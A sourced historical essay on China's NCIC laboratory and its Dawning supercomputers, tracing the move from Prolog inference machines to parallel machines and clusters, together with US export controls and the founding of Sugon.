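# China's National Research Center for Intelligent Computing Systems and the Dawning supercomputers

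## Why a center for "intelligent computers" decided to build parallel machines

The National Research Center for Intelligent Computing Systems (NCIC) is a Chinese state laboratory for computer design that opened in Beijing in March 1990. It belongs to the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It was named for its original purpose of developing "intelligent computers", which in the 1980s meant machines whose hardware carried out logical reasoning, much as ordinary hardware carries out arithmetic. By 1992 NCIC had turned away from that goal. It instead built general-purpose parallel computers, in which several processors share one job. This work led to the Dawning supercomputers and the company now called Sugon.

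The Chinese Academy of Sciences, in *Dawning 1*, credits the center with building the country's first computer of this kind, finished in 1993, and with laying the foundation for China's rise in supercomputing and artificial intelligence. The academy is judging its own laboratory, but it is clear enough that the later machines descend from NCIC's first one, so the choice of 1990–92 deserves close attention.

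### The 863 Program and the Japanese example

NCIC's money came from the 863 Program, China's state plan for high-technology research, named for the year and month it was proposed, March 1986. Four senior scientists proposed it and Deng Xiaoping personally approved it, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*. The American numerical analyst David Kahaner described the plan in *Computing and related S&T activities in China (PRC)* (1991), drawing on a visit in June 1991 and extensive reading in translation. Information technology was one of the program's five main fields and had three parts: information acquisition, optoelectronics and intelligent computing. Together, the three parts had about 300 projects and 2,500 scientists and technicians.

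The goals of intelligent computing, numbered 863-306, were to bring together China's best people in computer design and AI, follow developments abroad, work out the theory and key technology of intelligent computers, and start an industry to make them. Following developments abroad was central to the whole program. In the month NCIC opened, Jiang Xinsong, who chaired the program's automation field, called the program a "high-technology tracking plan" in a newspaper article that appears in JPRS's *Science & Technology China* (1990), an American government translation series.

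In computing, the obvious project to track was Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, recalls that the proposal shocked the West, where researchers soon reoriented their own work to match it. The research plan of March 1982, JIPDEC's *第5世代のコンピュータ研究開発計画*, called for a new kind of computer that would come into practical use in the 1990s. Chinese engineers could read about it in their own journals. One article, *The Fifth Generation Computer Is Being Developed in Japan*, reported that a new institute called ICOT would do the work in three stages over ten years, with researchers no older than 35. The finished computer was to solve problems by inference, manage a knowledge base and communicate with its users through an intelligent interface.

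### What an inference machine was

The languages of this research were Lisp, which manipulates lists of symbols, and Prolog, in which a program consists of facts and rules. A very small Prolog program looks like this:

```
parent(wei, mei).
parent(mei, jun).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).

?- grandparent(wei, Who).
```

The first two lines record that Wei is a parent of Mei and Mei is a parent of Jun. The third is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if some Y is a child of X and a parent of Z. The last line is a query for Wei's grandchildren. The programmer hasn't written a procedure for finding them. The system matches the query to the rule, then has to prove that Wei is a parent of some Y and that Y is a parent of some Z. The first fact gives Mei as Y, and the second gives Jun as Z, which is the answer. With thousands of facts, many matches fail, and the system has to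 undo them and try the next possibility.

An ordinary processor can do all this, but each matching step takes a string of simple instructions. An inference machine has the matching and backing up built into its circuits, and its designers measure its speed in logical inferences per second. In a paper on a Prolog machine they had designed at the Changsha Institute of Technology, Zhang Chenxi and Ci Yungui wrote that inference machines in Japan and the United States had reached several hundred thousand. They added that most of these machines could not handle Prolog's database operations, could not calculate quickly with numbers, or both. Slow numerical calculation would matter a good deal in the argument over what NCIC should build.

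Chinese researchers had their own reasons for wanting an inference machine. Wang (1987), in *A Prolog Intelligent Database System*, expected the next generation of computers to process knowledge for their users, and valued Prolog because it could describe both the knowledge in the machine and the user's questions. Language was also a practical motive, since Chinese is awkward to type, and Kahaner found that many of the intelligent-computing projects involved processing Chinese characters. At Harbin, Wu (1987), in *An Implementation Of A Parallel Intelligent System*, reported a running prototype with four Lisp processors and a stronger system under construction for translating Russian into Chinese. Gao, Chen and colleagues (1987) presented the national effort to an international conference in *An overall structure of intelligent computer program in China*.

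By September 1990 the government had counted 47 accomplishments in intelligent computing, nearly half the total for the program's information-technology field. It rated 12 of them world-level. According to figures Kahaner passed on, only five had begun to spread into use.

### What China's computer users were short of

Most buyers of large computers wanted fast arithmetic, which is measured in flops, or floating-point operations per second. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. ICT's Model 757 of 1983 was rated at 10 megaflops, or ten million operations a second, according to the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2020).

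Supercomputer makers quote two speeds, peak and Linpack, and the difference matters for every machine in the Dawning line. Peak speed is the number of processors multiplied by the highest speed each could reach if it never waited for data. Linpack speed is measured by having the computer solve a very large set of linear equations, a standard test used to rank the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers. Fu Xianghe's *The Dawning High-performance Computer* (2009) lists a peak of 11 trillion flops for the Dawning 4000A of 2004 and a Linpack result of about 8.06 trillion, a little under three quarters of the peak. The fraction can be much lower on programs that are less regular than Linpack.

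Fast computers were hard to import because COCOM, the Western committee that coordinated limits on technology exports to communist countries until 1994, restricted their sale to China. Fu describes a "glass house" at a Chinese oil-prospecting company around 1990. The United States let the company buy a high-performance computer only for oil exploration, so the machine stood in a transparent room to which American engineers held the key. Song Jian, then head of the State Science and Technology Commission, called the room a disgrace to China. Some other sales seem to have gone through more easily. Kahaner noted that four small Convex supercomputers won approval in March 1991, for uses such as seismology, oil reserves and weather. None of this work called for logical inference, so a Prolog machine that was slow with numbers would not have helped the oil company.

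### The center and its director

According to NCIC's 1990s web page, *National Research Center for Intelligent Computing System*, ICT housed and administered the center, while the expert committee for the intelligent-computer theme and the State Science and Technology Commission jointly supervised its research. The commission also chose the director from candidates across the country. The center then had more than 60 employees, including 15 researchers with doctorates, and over a hundred people from universities and other institutes worked on its projects or came as guests. *HPCN in China*, a survey of high-performance computing by the European research consortium ERCIM, gives a later count of 80 employees. Visiting lecturers included Patterson (processor design), Feigenbaum (expert systems) and Hopfield (neural networks).

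The same web page lists parallel and distributed computers first among the center's aims, and "marketable" parallel machines first among its key projects. Research on intelligent systems comes third, emphasizing natural input and output, such as handwriting. But NCIC wrote this after 1993, when its first machine was already on sale. The aims Kahaner found in the program's documents in 1991 were still those of an intelligent-computer project, and the only parallel computers Kahaner came across on that visit were some old imported systems that nobody seemed to be using seriously. The published literature described several small parallel machines elsewhere in China.

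The director, Li Guojie, had worked on both intelligent computers and parallel computing. Purdue University's *Dr. Guojie Li* records that Li earned a doctorate there, held a postdoctoral post at Illinois and returned to China in 1987 to join ICT. Li's research covered intelligent computer systems, efficient search methods and arrays of processors on chips. Prolog systems run programs by searching for solutions, and Fu remarks that this research was closely related to the Fifth Generation project. Li therefore knew intelligent computers as a researcher and had less to gain than most from abandoning them, but the work on processor arrays was already parallel computing.

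### The argument over direction

Almost everything known about the argument comes from the side that won it. Fu, a doctoral student at the academy's graduate university, drew on material from the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT) and a December 2007 interview with Li, and names nobody who argued for building an intelligent computer. Li has written about Dawning many times. ICT lists fourteen essays, including a memoir of how the first machine came about and one whose title translates as "Dawn ahead, victory in sight".

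According to Fu, the first argument for an intelligent computer was that the program had made building one its goal. Japan's example was also very influential. Another reason was that designers of large computers in China and abroad were used to building the central processing boards themselves from integrated circuits, a practice the Fifth Generation machines continued. Parallel computers made from standard parts looked promising, but the field was young and its direction was uncertain.

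The experts who reviewed the question included Li, Ji Fusheng of the State Science and Technology Commission and Wang Chengwei of the program's intelligent-computer committee. After repeated surveys of the industry, they concluded that it had matured around international standards and that a Prolog machine that did not follow them had little future. They probably reasoned that a special machine needs its own processor, compilers and programs, and that a small group of users has to pay for all of them. Makers of ordinary microprocessors sell in large numbers and release a faster chip every year or two, so ordinary software on a cheap chip eventually catches up with the special hardware. The Chinese paper *The Computers Architectures Oriented to Artificial Intelligence Application* lists nearly the whole computer among the things designers had to reconsider, from the programming language through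 the processors and the links between them to memory and input and output.

So the experts decided that the hardware would be general-purpose and the intelligence would come from application programs running on it. NCIC would buy commercial microprocessors and build parallel computers around them, beginning with a server in which several processors share one memory.

Fu lists four reasons for that first target, taken from ICT's material:

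- A multiprocessor server gave more performance for its price than a minicomputer such as the VAX or an IBM mainframe.
- Parallel computing was still immature abroad and no company had a monopoly, so China had a chance of catching up.
- The hard part of a multiprocessor was its software, and this shift of difficulty away from hardware favored China.
- Once NCIC had mastered the technique, it could easily extend it into a series of products.

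None of the four reasons mentions the inference machine. They explain why NCIC chose one kind of general-purpose computer over others, so the argument about standards is the only one against building an intelligent computer. The second reason seems slightly at odds with that argument, which holds that the industry was mature. The two are consistent if the parts were standard but the ways of combining them were not, which is a fair description of 1990. Fu does not say why software suited China better, as the third reason claims. The most likely explanation is that good programmers were easier to find than modern chip factories, and that no export committee could restrict them.

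Starting with a small parallel machine had independent support. In *计算机科学技术发展战略研究*, a ten-year strategy paper, a study group of the China Computer Federation judged that parallel machines with a few processors, up to a dozen or so, were close to maturity and already had many uses. Machines with thousands of processors were at an early stage and awkward to program, and they often ran far below their peak speed.

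Japan's Fifth Generation project was winding down in 1992, about when the 863 Program released 2 million yuan for NCIC's first parallel computer. The project had produced working inference machines but found hardly any customers for them, while ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run Prolog and Lisp as software. This is the outcome one would expect from the argument about standards, and NCIC's experts had made their choice before it was known. Japan's trade ministry then began a ten-year program called Real World Computing, with 16 companies and about 70 billion yen, which Fu counts among the efforts to reach a trillion operations a second.

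The outcome is weaker evidence about parallel computing as such, because Japan's later inference machines were parallel too. Gao, Wang and colleagues (1991) presented a Chinese parallel inference machine in Tokyo eighteen months after NCIC opened, in *Development of the parallel inference machine RAP/LOP-WAM and its optimized parallel compiler*. One of its designers, Wang Dingxing of Tsinghua University, served on the program's intelligent-computer expert committee from its first term until 1998, according to the department's history. At least one member of the committee that supervised NCIC was therefore still publishing on inference hardware in 1991. The paper may report older work, so it doesn't show that Wang disagreed with the change of direction, but it suggests that the program continued both lines of work for a time and that the break was less clean than Fu describes.

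Others drew a different lesson from the same events. Dai (2004), in *Man-Computer Cooperative Intelligent Science and Intelligent Technology*, looks back on the Japanese and Chinese projects and reports that Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's missile program, thought an intelligent computer had been the wrong aim. Qian wanted systems in which people and machines reason together. On this view, better processors would not have solved the problem, which was the idea of automating intelligence.

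The experts of the early 1990s were right about Prolog machines, but their argument would have failed as a general rule that special hardware for AI has no future, because neural networks eventually created a market big enough to pay for it. In *Historic breakthroughs and great challenges in intelligent computing technology*, Li (2025) doesn't discuss the decision at NCIC, but observes that older, symbolic AI never achieved large-scale use and that the breakthrough came from neural networks. He also suggests that chips designed for one class of AI work may become mainstream in the long run.

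### The AI work that stayed

NCIC did give some attention to the second half of the new plan, intelligent applications on ordinary computers. Its web page lists a publishing system for color images and text, and projects on recognizing printed and handwritten Chinese characters, machine translation, office automation and distributed AI, in which several programs cooperate on a problem. This work was modest compared with the Fifth Generation's ambitions, and it suited the state of the field. In their review *人工智能进展*, the Chinese AI researchers Shi, Xu and Lu found practical uses for expert systems, machine translation and computer vision, and welcome progress in more basic research, but no major breakthrough.

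NCIC often picked the best results from competitions among research teams around the country and turned them into products. It had plenty of character recognition systems to choose from. Kahaner mentions one from Tsinghua that read about 30 characters a second on a personal computer, and a somewhat faster one from Nankai University.

Character recognition and publishing got furthest. The company NCIC set up in 1993 to sell its first parallel computer also offered a recognition system for printed Chinese and a publishing system that ran on workstations. NCIC names no products for machine translation or distributed AI. ERCIM's survey, which dates from 1996 or later, lists the center's research topics as parallel hardware, operating systems and programming environments, but the survey was about high-performance computing and may have left out other work.

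## The first two machines: Dawning 1 and Dawning 1000

NCIC's engineers developed their first parallel computer, Dawning 1, mostly in California. A year after the center opened, most of Li Guojie's team had just finished master's degrees or doctorates. The team worked in four groups, on system software, hardware, applications and theory. In 1992 it received 2 million yuan from the 863 Program, about $360,000 at the official exchange rate. According to Fu, hardware ordered in China took too long to arrive, and the center was also short of system software, parts and tools. It therefore sent five engineers, including Chen Hong'an and Fan Jianping, to work in seclusion in Silicon Valley. They came home 11 months later, in February 1993, with a few circuit boards they had only begun to debug.

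Dawning 1 passed its state appraisal, a formal review by experts, in 1993. *Science and Technology Daily* (2014), a state newspaper, dates the machine to October of that year, probably the month of the appraisal. Fu writes that development took one year, compared with five or six for the big Chinese computers of the 1980s. The time from the engineers' departure to October 1993 was about 19 months, which is still fast. The comparison slightly favors Dawning 1, though, because its designers bought their processors, while the builders of the older machines had designed their own.

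### Several processors, one memory

Dawning 1 was a symmetric multiprocessor (SMP), a machine in which several processors share one memory and one copy of the operating system. Any processor can run any program or any part of the operating system. Dawning 1 used Motorola 88100s, general-purpose processors that handled both integer and floating-point arithmetic and that Motorola also sold to makers of workstations and servers. NCIC continued to work with Motorola, and according to ERCIM the two started a joint laboratory in 1996.

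Each processor in such a machine has a cache, a small, fast store for copies of the data it used most recently. Without caches, the processors would spend much of their time waiting to use the shared memory. But when one processor changes a value, the other caches may still hold the old one. Each cache therefore monitors all traffic to memory and discards or updates its copy when another processor changes the value.

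Chinese writers often credit Dawning 1 with 640 million operations a second, which is almost certainly the combined instruction rate of 16 processors. ERCIM lists the machine with 4 to 16 processors, so each processor would have to run 160 million instructions a second in the 4-processor version and 40 million in the 16-processor version. An 88100 could start at most one instruction per clock cycle, and chips of its generation ran at a few tens of millions of cycles a second, so only the 16-processor version fits. To reach 640 million floating-point operations a second, all 16 processors would have to start a new one every cycle, leaving no cycles for fetching data or repeating a loop. The 4-processor version could run at most about 160 million instructions a second, and considerably fewer useful arithmetic operations.

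### The parallel Unix kernel

The harder part was the kernel, the core of the operating system, which allocates memory, starts programs and controls the disks. NCIC bought the source code of AT&T's Unix and modified it into a system called SNIX, which followed the industry standard POSIX. Sources don't quite agree on when. Fu mentions SNIX in connection with Dawning 1000, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls it China's first parallel Unix and dates it to 1992. The earlier date is more likely, since Fu also counts a parallel kernel among the achievements of Dawning 1. But in 1992 the boards were still being worked on in California, so the first SNIX can't have run on a finished Dawning 1.

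Unix grew up on computers with one processor, and much of its code relied on that. Suppose the kernel keeps a count of free pages, the blocks in which it hands out memory, and the count stands at 100. Processors A and B each take a page at nearly the same moment:

```
Step   Processor A      Processor B      Count in memory
1      reads 100                         100
2                       reads 100        100
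3      subtracts 1                       100
4                       subtracts 1      100
5      writes 99                         99
6                       writes 99        99
```

Two pages are gone but the count has fallen by only one, so the kernel will eventually try to hand out a page that isn't there. On a single processor, the kernel prevents this by not switching to another program in the middle of an update, but that doesn't help when two processors are running at once.

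The remedy is a lock, a word in memory that holds 0 when the count is free and 1 when a processor is working on it. The 88100 has an instruction that swaps a value in the processor with a value in memory in one indivisible step. A processor tries to take the lock by swapping in a 1. If it gets back a 0, it has the lock, updates the count and writes 0 to release it. If it gets back a 1, another processor has the lock, and it must try again. The swap has to be indivisible because if the processors read the lock and set it in separate steps, both could read 0 before either wrote 1. In the example, B can't read the count until A has written 99, so B writes 98.

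The kernel needs many locks, each protecting one table or queue, because a single lock around the whole kernel would waste processors. If programs spend a fifth of their time in the kernel, and only one processor can be there at a time, five processors are enough to keep it permanently busy, and the other eleven in a full Dawning 1 would add nothing. But having many locks can lead to deadlock. If one processor holds the memory lock and needs the disk lock, while another holds the disk lock and needs the memory lock, both will wait forever. Programmers avoid this by taking locks in the same order everywhere. They also have to find every place in a large body of inherited code where two processors might interfere with each other, and a mistake may show up only once in millions of runs, when the timing is unlucky.

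Users could also divide their own programs into threads, parts that share the program's memory and can run on different processors. Fu counts support for fine-grained threads, each doing only a little work, among the machine's technical advances. *Design and Implementation of a Parallel ART Algorithm on Dawning 1* describes using threads for the algebraic reconstruction technique (ART), which builds a picture of the inside of an object from measurements of rays that have passed through it, as in a medical scanner. Each ray gives one equation, in which the unknown brightnesses along its path add up to the measured value. The program starts from a guess, compares it with each measurement, spreads the difference over the points on the ray, and repeats this until the picture barely changes. The researchers split this work into threads and reported a good speed-up. Shared memory suits the method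 because every thread can reach the whole picture.

### Dawning 1000 and message passing

An SMP can't grow very far, because every added processor competes for the same memory. NCIC built its next machine, the Dawning 1000 of 1995, as a massively parallel processor (MPP). Each node in an MPP has its own processor and memory and exchanges messages with the others over a purpose-built network. The Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences reports 36 nodes and a peak of 2.5 gigaflops, or 2.5 billion flops, while ERCIM lists 32 nodes. Probably 32 nodes did the calculating, at a little under 80 megaflops each, and the other four handled disks and users.

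No node of an MPP can read another node's memory. In the earlier example, one node would hold the count of free pages and process the other nodes' requests one at a time. That removes the need for a lock, but a message takes far longer than a memory access. The programmer also has to decide which node will store each piece of data.

How efficient this is depends on how much the nodes calculate for each message. A simulation of heat spreading across a square plate might use a grid of 3,200 by 3,200 points, where each new temperature depends on the neighboring points. If 32 nodes take 100 rows each, every node updates 320,000 points per step and needs only the two rows just beyond its edges from its neighbors. Those rows hold 6,400 values, or 2% of the number the node calculates. On a grid of 320 by 320 points, each node has 10 rows, or 3,200 points, and needs 640 values, which is 20%. The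 same machine can therefore be less efficient on a small problem than on a large one.

Fu calls Dawning 1000 the first Chinese parallel computer to exceed a billion floating-point operations a second in actual use. That would be at least 40% of its peak, which is respectable for a machine of this kind, but Fu does not say which program reached that speed. The machine won a first prize in the national science and technology awards in 1997. On Song Jian's instructions, the government used Dawning 1000s to set up national high-performance computing centers.

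### DNA and a laser crystal

The best-documented scientific work run on Dawning 1000 was done by a joint team of mathematicians, physicists and biophysicists in the mid-1990s. *Origin of High Performance Computing* (Jin, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team used Dawning 1000 to calculate the overall electronic structure of natural DNA and the electron states of LBO, a crystal used with lasers. The team came from three institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the University of Science and Technology Beijing and NCIC.

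Calculations of this sort typically lead to what mathematicians call a generalized eigenvalue problem, and the team also worked on solving these in parallel. The equation is

H c = E S c

Here H is a matrix, or table of numbers, that describes the energies of the electrons and how they interact with the atoms. S measures how much the electron clouds of different atoms overlap. The computer has to find each energy E that an electron can have, and the list of numbers c that describes where an electron with that energy is likely to be. In LBO, which can change the color of laser light, the gaps between these energies help determine which colors pass through. Natural DNA is hard to calculate because its sequence does not repeat, so a physicist can't solve one small unit and reuse the answer for the rest of the molecule.

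A matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries and fills about 800 megabytes. That was an enormous amount of memory for a single computer in 1995, but divided among 32 nodes it comes to only 25 megabytes each. Solving the full problem by standard methods would take something like ten trillion operations, or nearly three hours at a billion operations a second and over 11 days at the 10 megaflops of ICT's Model 757.

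According to Jin and colleagues, the physicists and biologists adapted their methods to the machine, while the mathematicians devised a scheme they called "black-box parallelism". They also proved convergence theorems, which guarantee that repeated approximations approach the right answer and help predict how long this will take. Jin and colleagues call the results high-level but give no energies, matrix sizes or running times. They are affiliated with the academy, and their main references for the episode are newspaper reports from March 1996. Two team members, the physicist Wang Dingsheng and the biologist Chen Runsheng, were later elected to the academy for computational work, which is better evidence that their colleagues valued it.

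### The embargo that fell in three days

According to a well-known story, the West lifted an export ban as soon as one of the early machines appeared. In Fu's version, the United States announced three days after Dawning 1000 appeared that it was ending its embargo on selling China computers capable of a billion operations a second. *Science and Technology Daily* gives the same interval and computing speed, but says that the machine was Dawning 1 and that COCOM made the announcement. Neither version cites an order or a document. It is very unlikely that two such announcements were made, each three days after a different machine appeared, so at least one version is probably wrong.

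The American decisions have dates and use millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a hardware rating like peak speed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1993 | The Clinton administration announces a plan to raise the supercomputer threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS |
| October 1993 | Dawning 1 appears |
| March 1994 | COCOM ends |
| Early 1995 | A new American review of the thresholds begins |
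| 1995 | Dawning 1000 appears |
| October 1995 | President Clinton announces new thresholds |
| January 1996 | The new thresholds take effect |

The 1993 plan came before Dawning 1's appraisal, so the appraisal can't have caused it. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, explains that the 1995 review grew out of talks about America's supercomputer export arrangement with Japan. Preparations had been under way for months when Clinton announced the result, so a Chinese machine completed three days before the announcement could not have prompted them.

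The new rule did not end the controls on China either. According to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, most computers up to 1,500 MTOPS already needed no license before the change. Afterward, civilian buyers in China could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without one, but military buyers still needed a license from 2,000 MTOPS upward. American companies sent China 77 high-performance computers without individual licenses between January 1996 and September 1997. None of these thresholds was set at a billion operations a second, or 1,000 MTOPS.

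A more modest claim is that Chinese machines gradually made the controls less useful. Ji Fusheng, one of the experts who had chosen the parallel route, makes a version of this claim in a passage that Fu quotes. He argues that Dawning's survival directly affected American embargo strategy, and points out that a 1998 American audit listed Dawning among China's own high-performance computers. He adds that the American performance limit on computers sold to China was then about the same as the performance of the Dawning models on the market.

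The logic is sound, because refusing to sell a country something it can make achieves little. Goodman and colleagues included computers built in Russia, China and India when they worked out the lowest threshold worth enforcing. However, they put that minimum at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and the American government rated the Dawning series at about 2,500, which matches Dawning 1000's published peak. The minimum was so high because American manufacturers were selling powerful machines, many of them SMPs, in numbers too large to track, and leaving Dawning 1000 out of the calculation would not have changed it.

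The audit Ji cites also supports the opposite conclusion. GAO's companion report lists Dawning as an example of China's limited capability. It describes the series as "based on U.S. technology" and finds that China, India and Russia made such computers in small quantities and of lower quality than American, Japanese and European ones. Fu cites an American technology-information center for the view that China had come very close to Western levels. GAO's judgment on the number of machines and their power is easier to reconcile with a 36-node computer.

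GAO found that US officials could not explain why they had set the military threshold at 2,000 MTOPS when their own study classed anything below 4,000 as uncontrollable. It also criticized the Stanford study for offering no hard evidence that such machines were beyond control. No document links the choice of threshold to Dawning, although the closeness of 2,500 to 2,000 might suggest a connection. The evidence rules out the three-day story as cause and effect, and doesn't establish even the coincidence in timing. Most likely, people at NCIC remembered that controls had loosened in the years their machines appeared, and the interval shrank as they retold the story.

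### The glass house

The story of the glass house, the transparent computer room at a Chinese oil-prospecting company, is better supported. Fu adds that the American engineers outside could follow every move the operators made and had access to all the data. Fu cites no document for this, but GAO describes similar license conditions. An American exporter might have to limit who could use a computer or inspect its logs and output. The buyer might have to let officials or company staff inspect the programs on short-notice visits or monitor the machine remotely.

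Even the engineers with the key are consistent with this system, because the US government left most of the monitoring to exporters. US officials could hardly have done it themselves in China, which did not let them inspect exported computers and reportedly agreed to do so only in June 1998. They worried that a computer bought to search for oil could also be used to design weapons. Specialists at the American nuclear laboratories told GAO that a user could easily hide what a machine was doing, and that finding out would take intrusive work by experts. In 1998 the Department of Energy concluded that, of the nuclear programs it had studied, China's stood to gain the most from such computers.

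So it is plausible that the room existed, although the arrangement may have been unusually strict. By 1998, Commerce Department officials said they no longer reviewed computer logs and had made no short-notice visits. It is harder to show that the humiliation led to Dawning. Song Jian's anger probably helped the case for spending money on Chinese computers, but ICT did not mention import restrictions when it gave its reasons for the design of Dawning 1.

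Locks and inspectors could control only individual machines. In a later *Export Controls* report, GAO judged the American system ineffective because a country could buy many smaller computers that needed no license and link them into a more powerful one.

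## From laboratory to company: the Dawning clusters and Sugon

After Dawning 1000, NCIC built its machines as clusters, which are groups of complete, mostly standard servers on a fast network. This is the same method of linking many smaller computers into a more powerful one that GAO saw as a weakness in the export rules. NCIC developed the clusters with a company that is now Sugon. Different sources date the company's origin to 1993, 1995 or 1996.

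### A company with two beginnings

The first two dates belong to different companies. NCIC set up a Dawning Company in 1993 to sell its first parallel computer, and ERCIM gives the month as June, shortly before the machine's appraisal. NCIC's web page mentions Dawning 1 but not Dawning 1000, so NCIC probably wrote it before the second machine came out in 1995. If so, NCIC can't have confused this sales company with a later one.

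The later company, Dawning Information Industry, dates from 1995. *DAWNING*, the company's description of itself as reproduced by its business partner Chelsio, gives the month as June. According to Fu, the science and information-industry ministries and the Chinese Academy of Sciences promoted the company to bring the 863 Program's results to market faster. Its founders counted the intellectual property in Dawning 1 as a contribution of 20 million yuan, ten times what the program had released to develop the machine. *Science and Technology Daily* adds that this technology helped attract outside money.

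ERCIM already calls the 1993 company by the 1995 company's name, so people at NCIC may have seen the later company as a continuation of the earlier one. Some later histories date the new company to 1996 without explaining why. That may have been its first full year of business.

The sales targets in ERCIM's survey were high: 250 to 300 machines in 1996, about 1,000 in 1997, and a tenth of the Chinese market for high-performance computers. Fu concedes that customers used Dawning 1 and Dawning 1000 less than NCIC had hoped.

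The record of Dawning's ownership is incomplete. The South China Morning Post's *China breaks new ground in supercomputer systems* (2004) reports that the Hong Kong-listed Shenzhen High-Tech Holdings acquired Dawning in 2001 for "$201 million", probably in Hong Kong dollars, or about US$26 million. Neither Fu nor *Science and Technology Daily* mentions the sale. Yet in 2014 *Science and Technology Daily* turned to an executive of the academy's holding company to explain Dawning's success, so the academy had either kept a stake or regained one. Dawning listed its shares in Shanghai that year.

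### What became of NCIC

Fu writes that NCIC merged with the company Dawning and became its research department, then separated after five years, in 2000, and returned to ICT. That puts the merger in about 1995. ERCIM's survey, from 1996 or later, still describes NCIC as a laboratory funded by the 863 Program, so the center kept its own identity after the merger.

The merger was meant to solve a familiar problem in China, where research institutes produced prototypes and companies sold something else. The separation suggests that a single organization didn't suit both kinds of work. Li Guojie and other leading designers went back to research and left selling to the company, but the two sides kept building machines together. ICT made this division of labor its general policy. In *做中国信息产业和高技术领域的“领头雁”*, Hou Xingyu (2003), an administrator at the institute, describes ICT as a generator of intellectual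 property that would license patents, sell technology or exchange it for shares. By Fu's count, Dawning technology worth more than 60 million yuan eventually went to the company, and some went to competitors. Lenovo, for example, received a method for testing server memory.

NCIC is harder to trace after 2000. *Status and Perspectives of Chinese Supercomputing Industry* (2015), by Sugon's president, Li Jun, lists it among several national centers set up on the strength of the Dawning machines, although NCIC came before the machines. *高性能计算的发展* (2016), a survey of high-performance computing by Zang, Cao and Sun, gives their affiliation as ICT, but Zang's email address still ends in ncic.ac.cn. The Chinese Academy of Sciences now writes about the center's work in the past tense. The center's name and some of its people evidently outlasted the merger, but there is no clear sign that it still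 operates as a separate laboratory.

### Leaving Unix alone

The move to clusters began with a decision about which customers to serve. After Dawning 1000, NCIC could keep pursuing speed in scientific calculation, which wins recognition from other researchers, or build what Fu calls a superserver, a machine that could also process business transactions and serve web pages. NCIC chose the superserver and gave up trying to match the world's best on any single measure.

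This was a bet on where the market was going. Fu reports that 90% of the machines on the TOP500 list were then either MPPs or vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. By the end of 1999, by Fu's count, the list included more than 300 superservers. That category must be broad, since the border between clusters and MPPs is vague. Li Jun still calls Dawning 2000 an MPP, but it is a cluster because each node was a complete server with a standard operating system.

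The operating system had been the main obstacle to sales. NCIC had modified Unix for its earlier machines, and Fu explains that programs bought abroad then stopped working on them. Such programs come as object code, the finished instructions for the processor, without the source code that programmers would need to adapt them. Object code depends on exact details of the operating system, such as the number that means "open a file" and the order in which the kernel takes the file's name and other information. If the kernel's programmers change one of these details, the program may crash, and only the company that made the program can fix it. A foreign software company had little reason to do that for a few Chinese machines.

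Li Guojie's remedy was to run AIX, IBM's version of Unix, on the nodes and allow no changes to it. NCIC would instead develop a cluster operating system, a layer of programs on top of AIX that managed hundreds of processors together. This layer had no industry standard yet, so NCIC could design it freely without breaking anyone's software.

According to Fu, the layer manages the system, its resources, its jobs and its files. AIX on each node tracks only that node, so it can start a program and give it memory but can't determine whether other nodes are free. Suppose a cluster has 64 nodes and one user's job occupies 40 of them for another ten hours. A second user needs 48 nodes and has to wait. A third needs 16 nodes for three hours. The layer keeps a table of all nodes and a queue of all jobs, so it can determine that the third job won't delay the second and start it at once on 16 of the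 24 free nodes. It then uses AIX on each of those nodes to start that node's share of the program, collects the output, and cleans up on all 16 if one part fails.

File management makes the disks of many nodes look like one. A program opens a file by name, and the layer finds the nodes that hold it. The layer can also split a large file into strips stored on different nodes. If each of eight nodes reads 50 megabytes a second, the program can receive up to 400.

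System management means watching for faults, which matters more as clusters grow. If each node breaks down once in five years on average, a cluster of 64 nodes has a breakdown about every four weeks, and a cluster of 4,640, the size of the largest Dawning machine of 2010, has one every nine or ten hours. Even switching on a large machine takes some skill. Li Jun writes that universities used to assemble their own clusters from ordinary hardware and free software, but that almost none still do because the quality is hard to guarantee.

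According to Fu, Dawning began to design its own circuit boards and adopt the open-source Linux operating system only some years later. Fu also says the Dawning 4000A had its own high-speed network, but a copy of the November 2004 TOP500 list at Parallel.ru gives the network as Myrinet, an American commercial product. The Chinese contribution was therefore probably in the software that used it.

### From Dawning 2000 to Nebulae

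The clusters grew from billions to quadrillions of operations a second in about twelve years. In the table, one teraflops is a trillion flops.

| Machine | Year | Processors | Peak (teraflops) | Linpack (teraflops) | TOP500 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawning 2000-II | 1999 | 164 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Dawning 3000 | 2001 | 280 | 0.4 | – | – |
| Dawning 4000A | 2004 | 2,560 AMD | 11.26 | 8.06 | 10 |
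| Dawning 5000A | 2008 | 7,680 AMD (four cores each) | 233.5 | 180.6 | 10 or 11 |
| Nebulae (part of Dawning 6000) | 2010 | 9,280 Intel and 4,640 Nvidia | 2,984 | 1,271 | 2 |

Chinese accounts put the Dawning 5000A tenth on the November 2008 TOP500 list, but the machine's entry in the TOP500 database, *Magic Cube*, now shows it eleventh. The organizers may have corrected the list afterward.

Dawning 4000A reached 72% of its peak speed on Linpack and Dawning 5000A reached 77%, but Nebulae reached only 43%. TOP500's *June 2010* (2010) still ranked Nebulae second in the world, and first by peak speed. The top-ranked machine, the American Jaguar, reached 75% of its peak.

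The difference comes from Nebulae's graphics processors (GPUs), a type of chip that was designed to draw images and can do many identical calculations at once. In *A Look at the 4640-GPU Nebulae Supercomputer*, the blogger mrb (2010) worked out the configuration from the published totals. Each of the 4,640 nodes had two Intel processors, with a combined peak speed of 128 gigaflops, and one Nvidia GPU, with a peak of 515 gigaflops. The total for all the nodes matches the official peak almost exactly, and the GPUs account for 80% of it.

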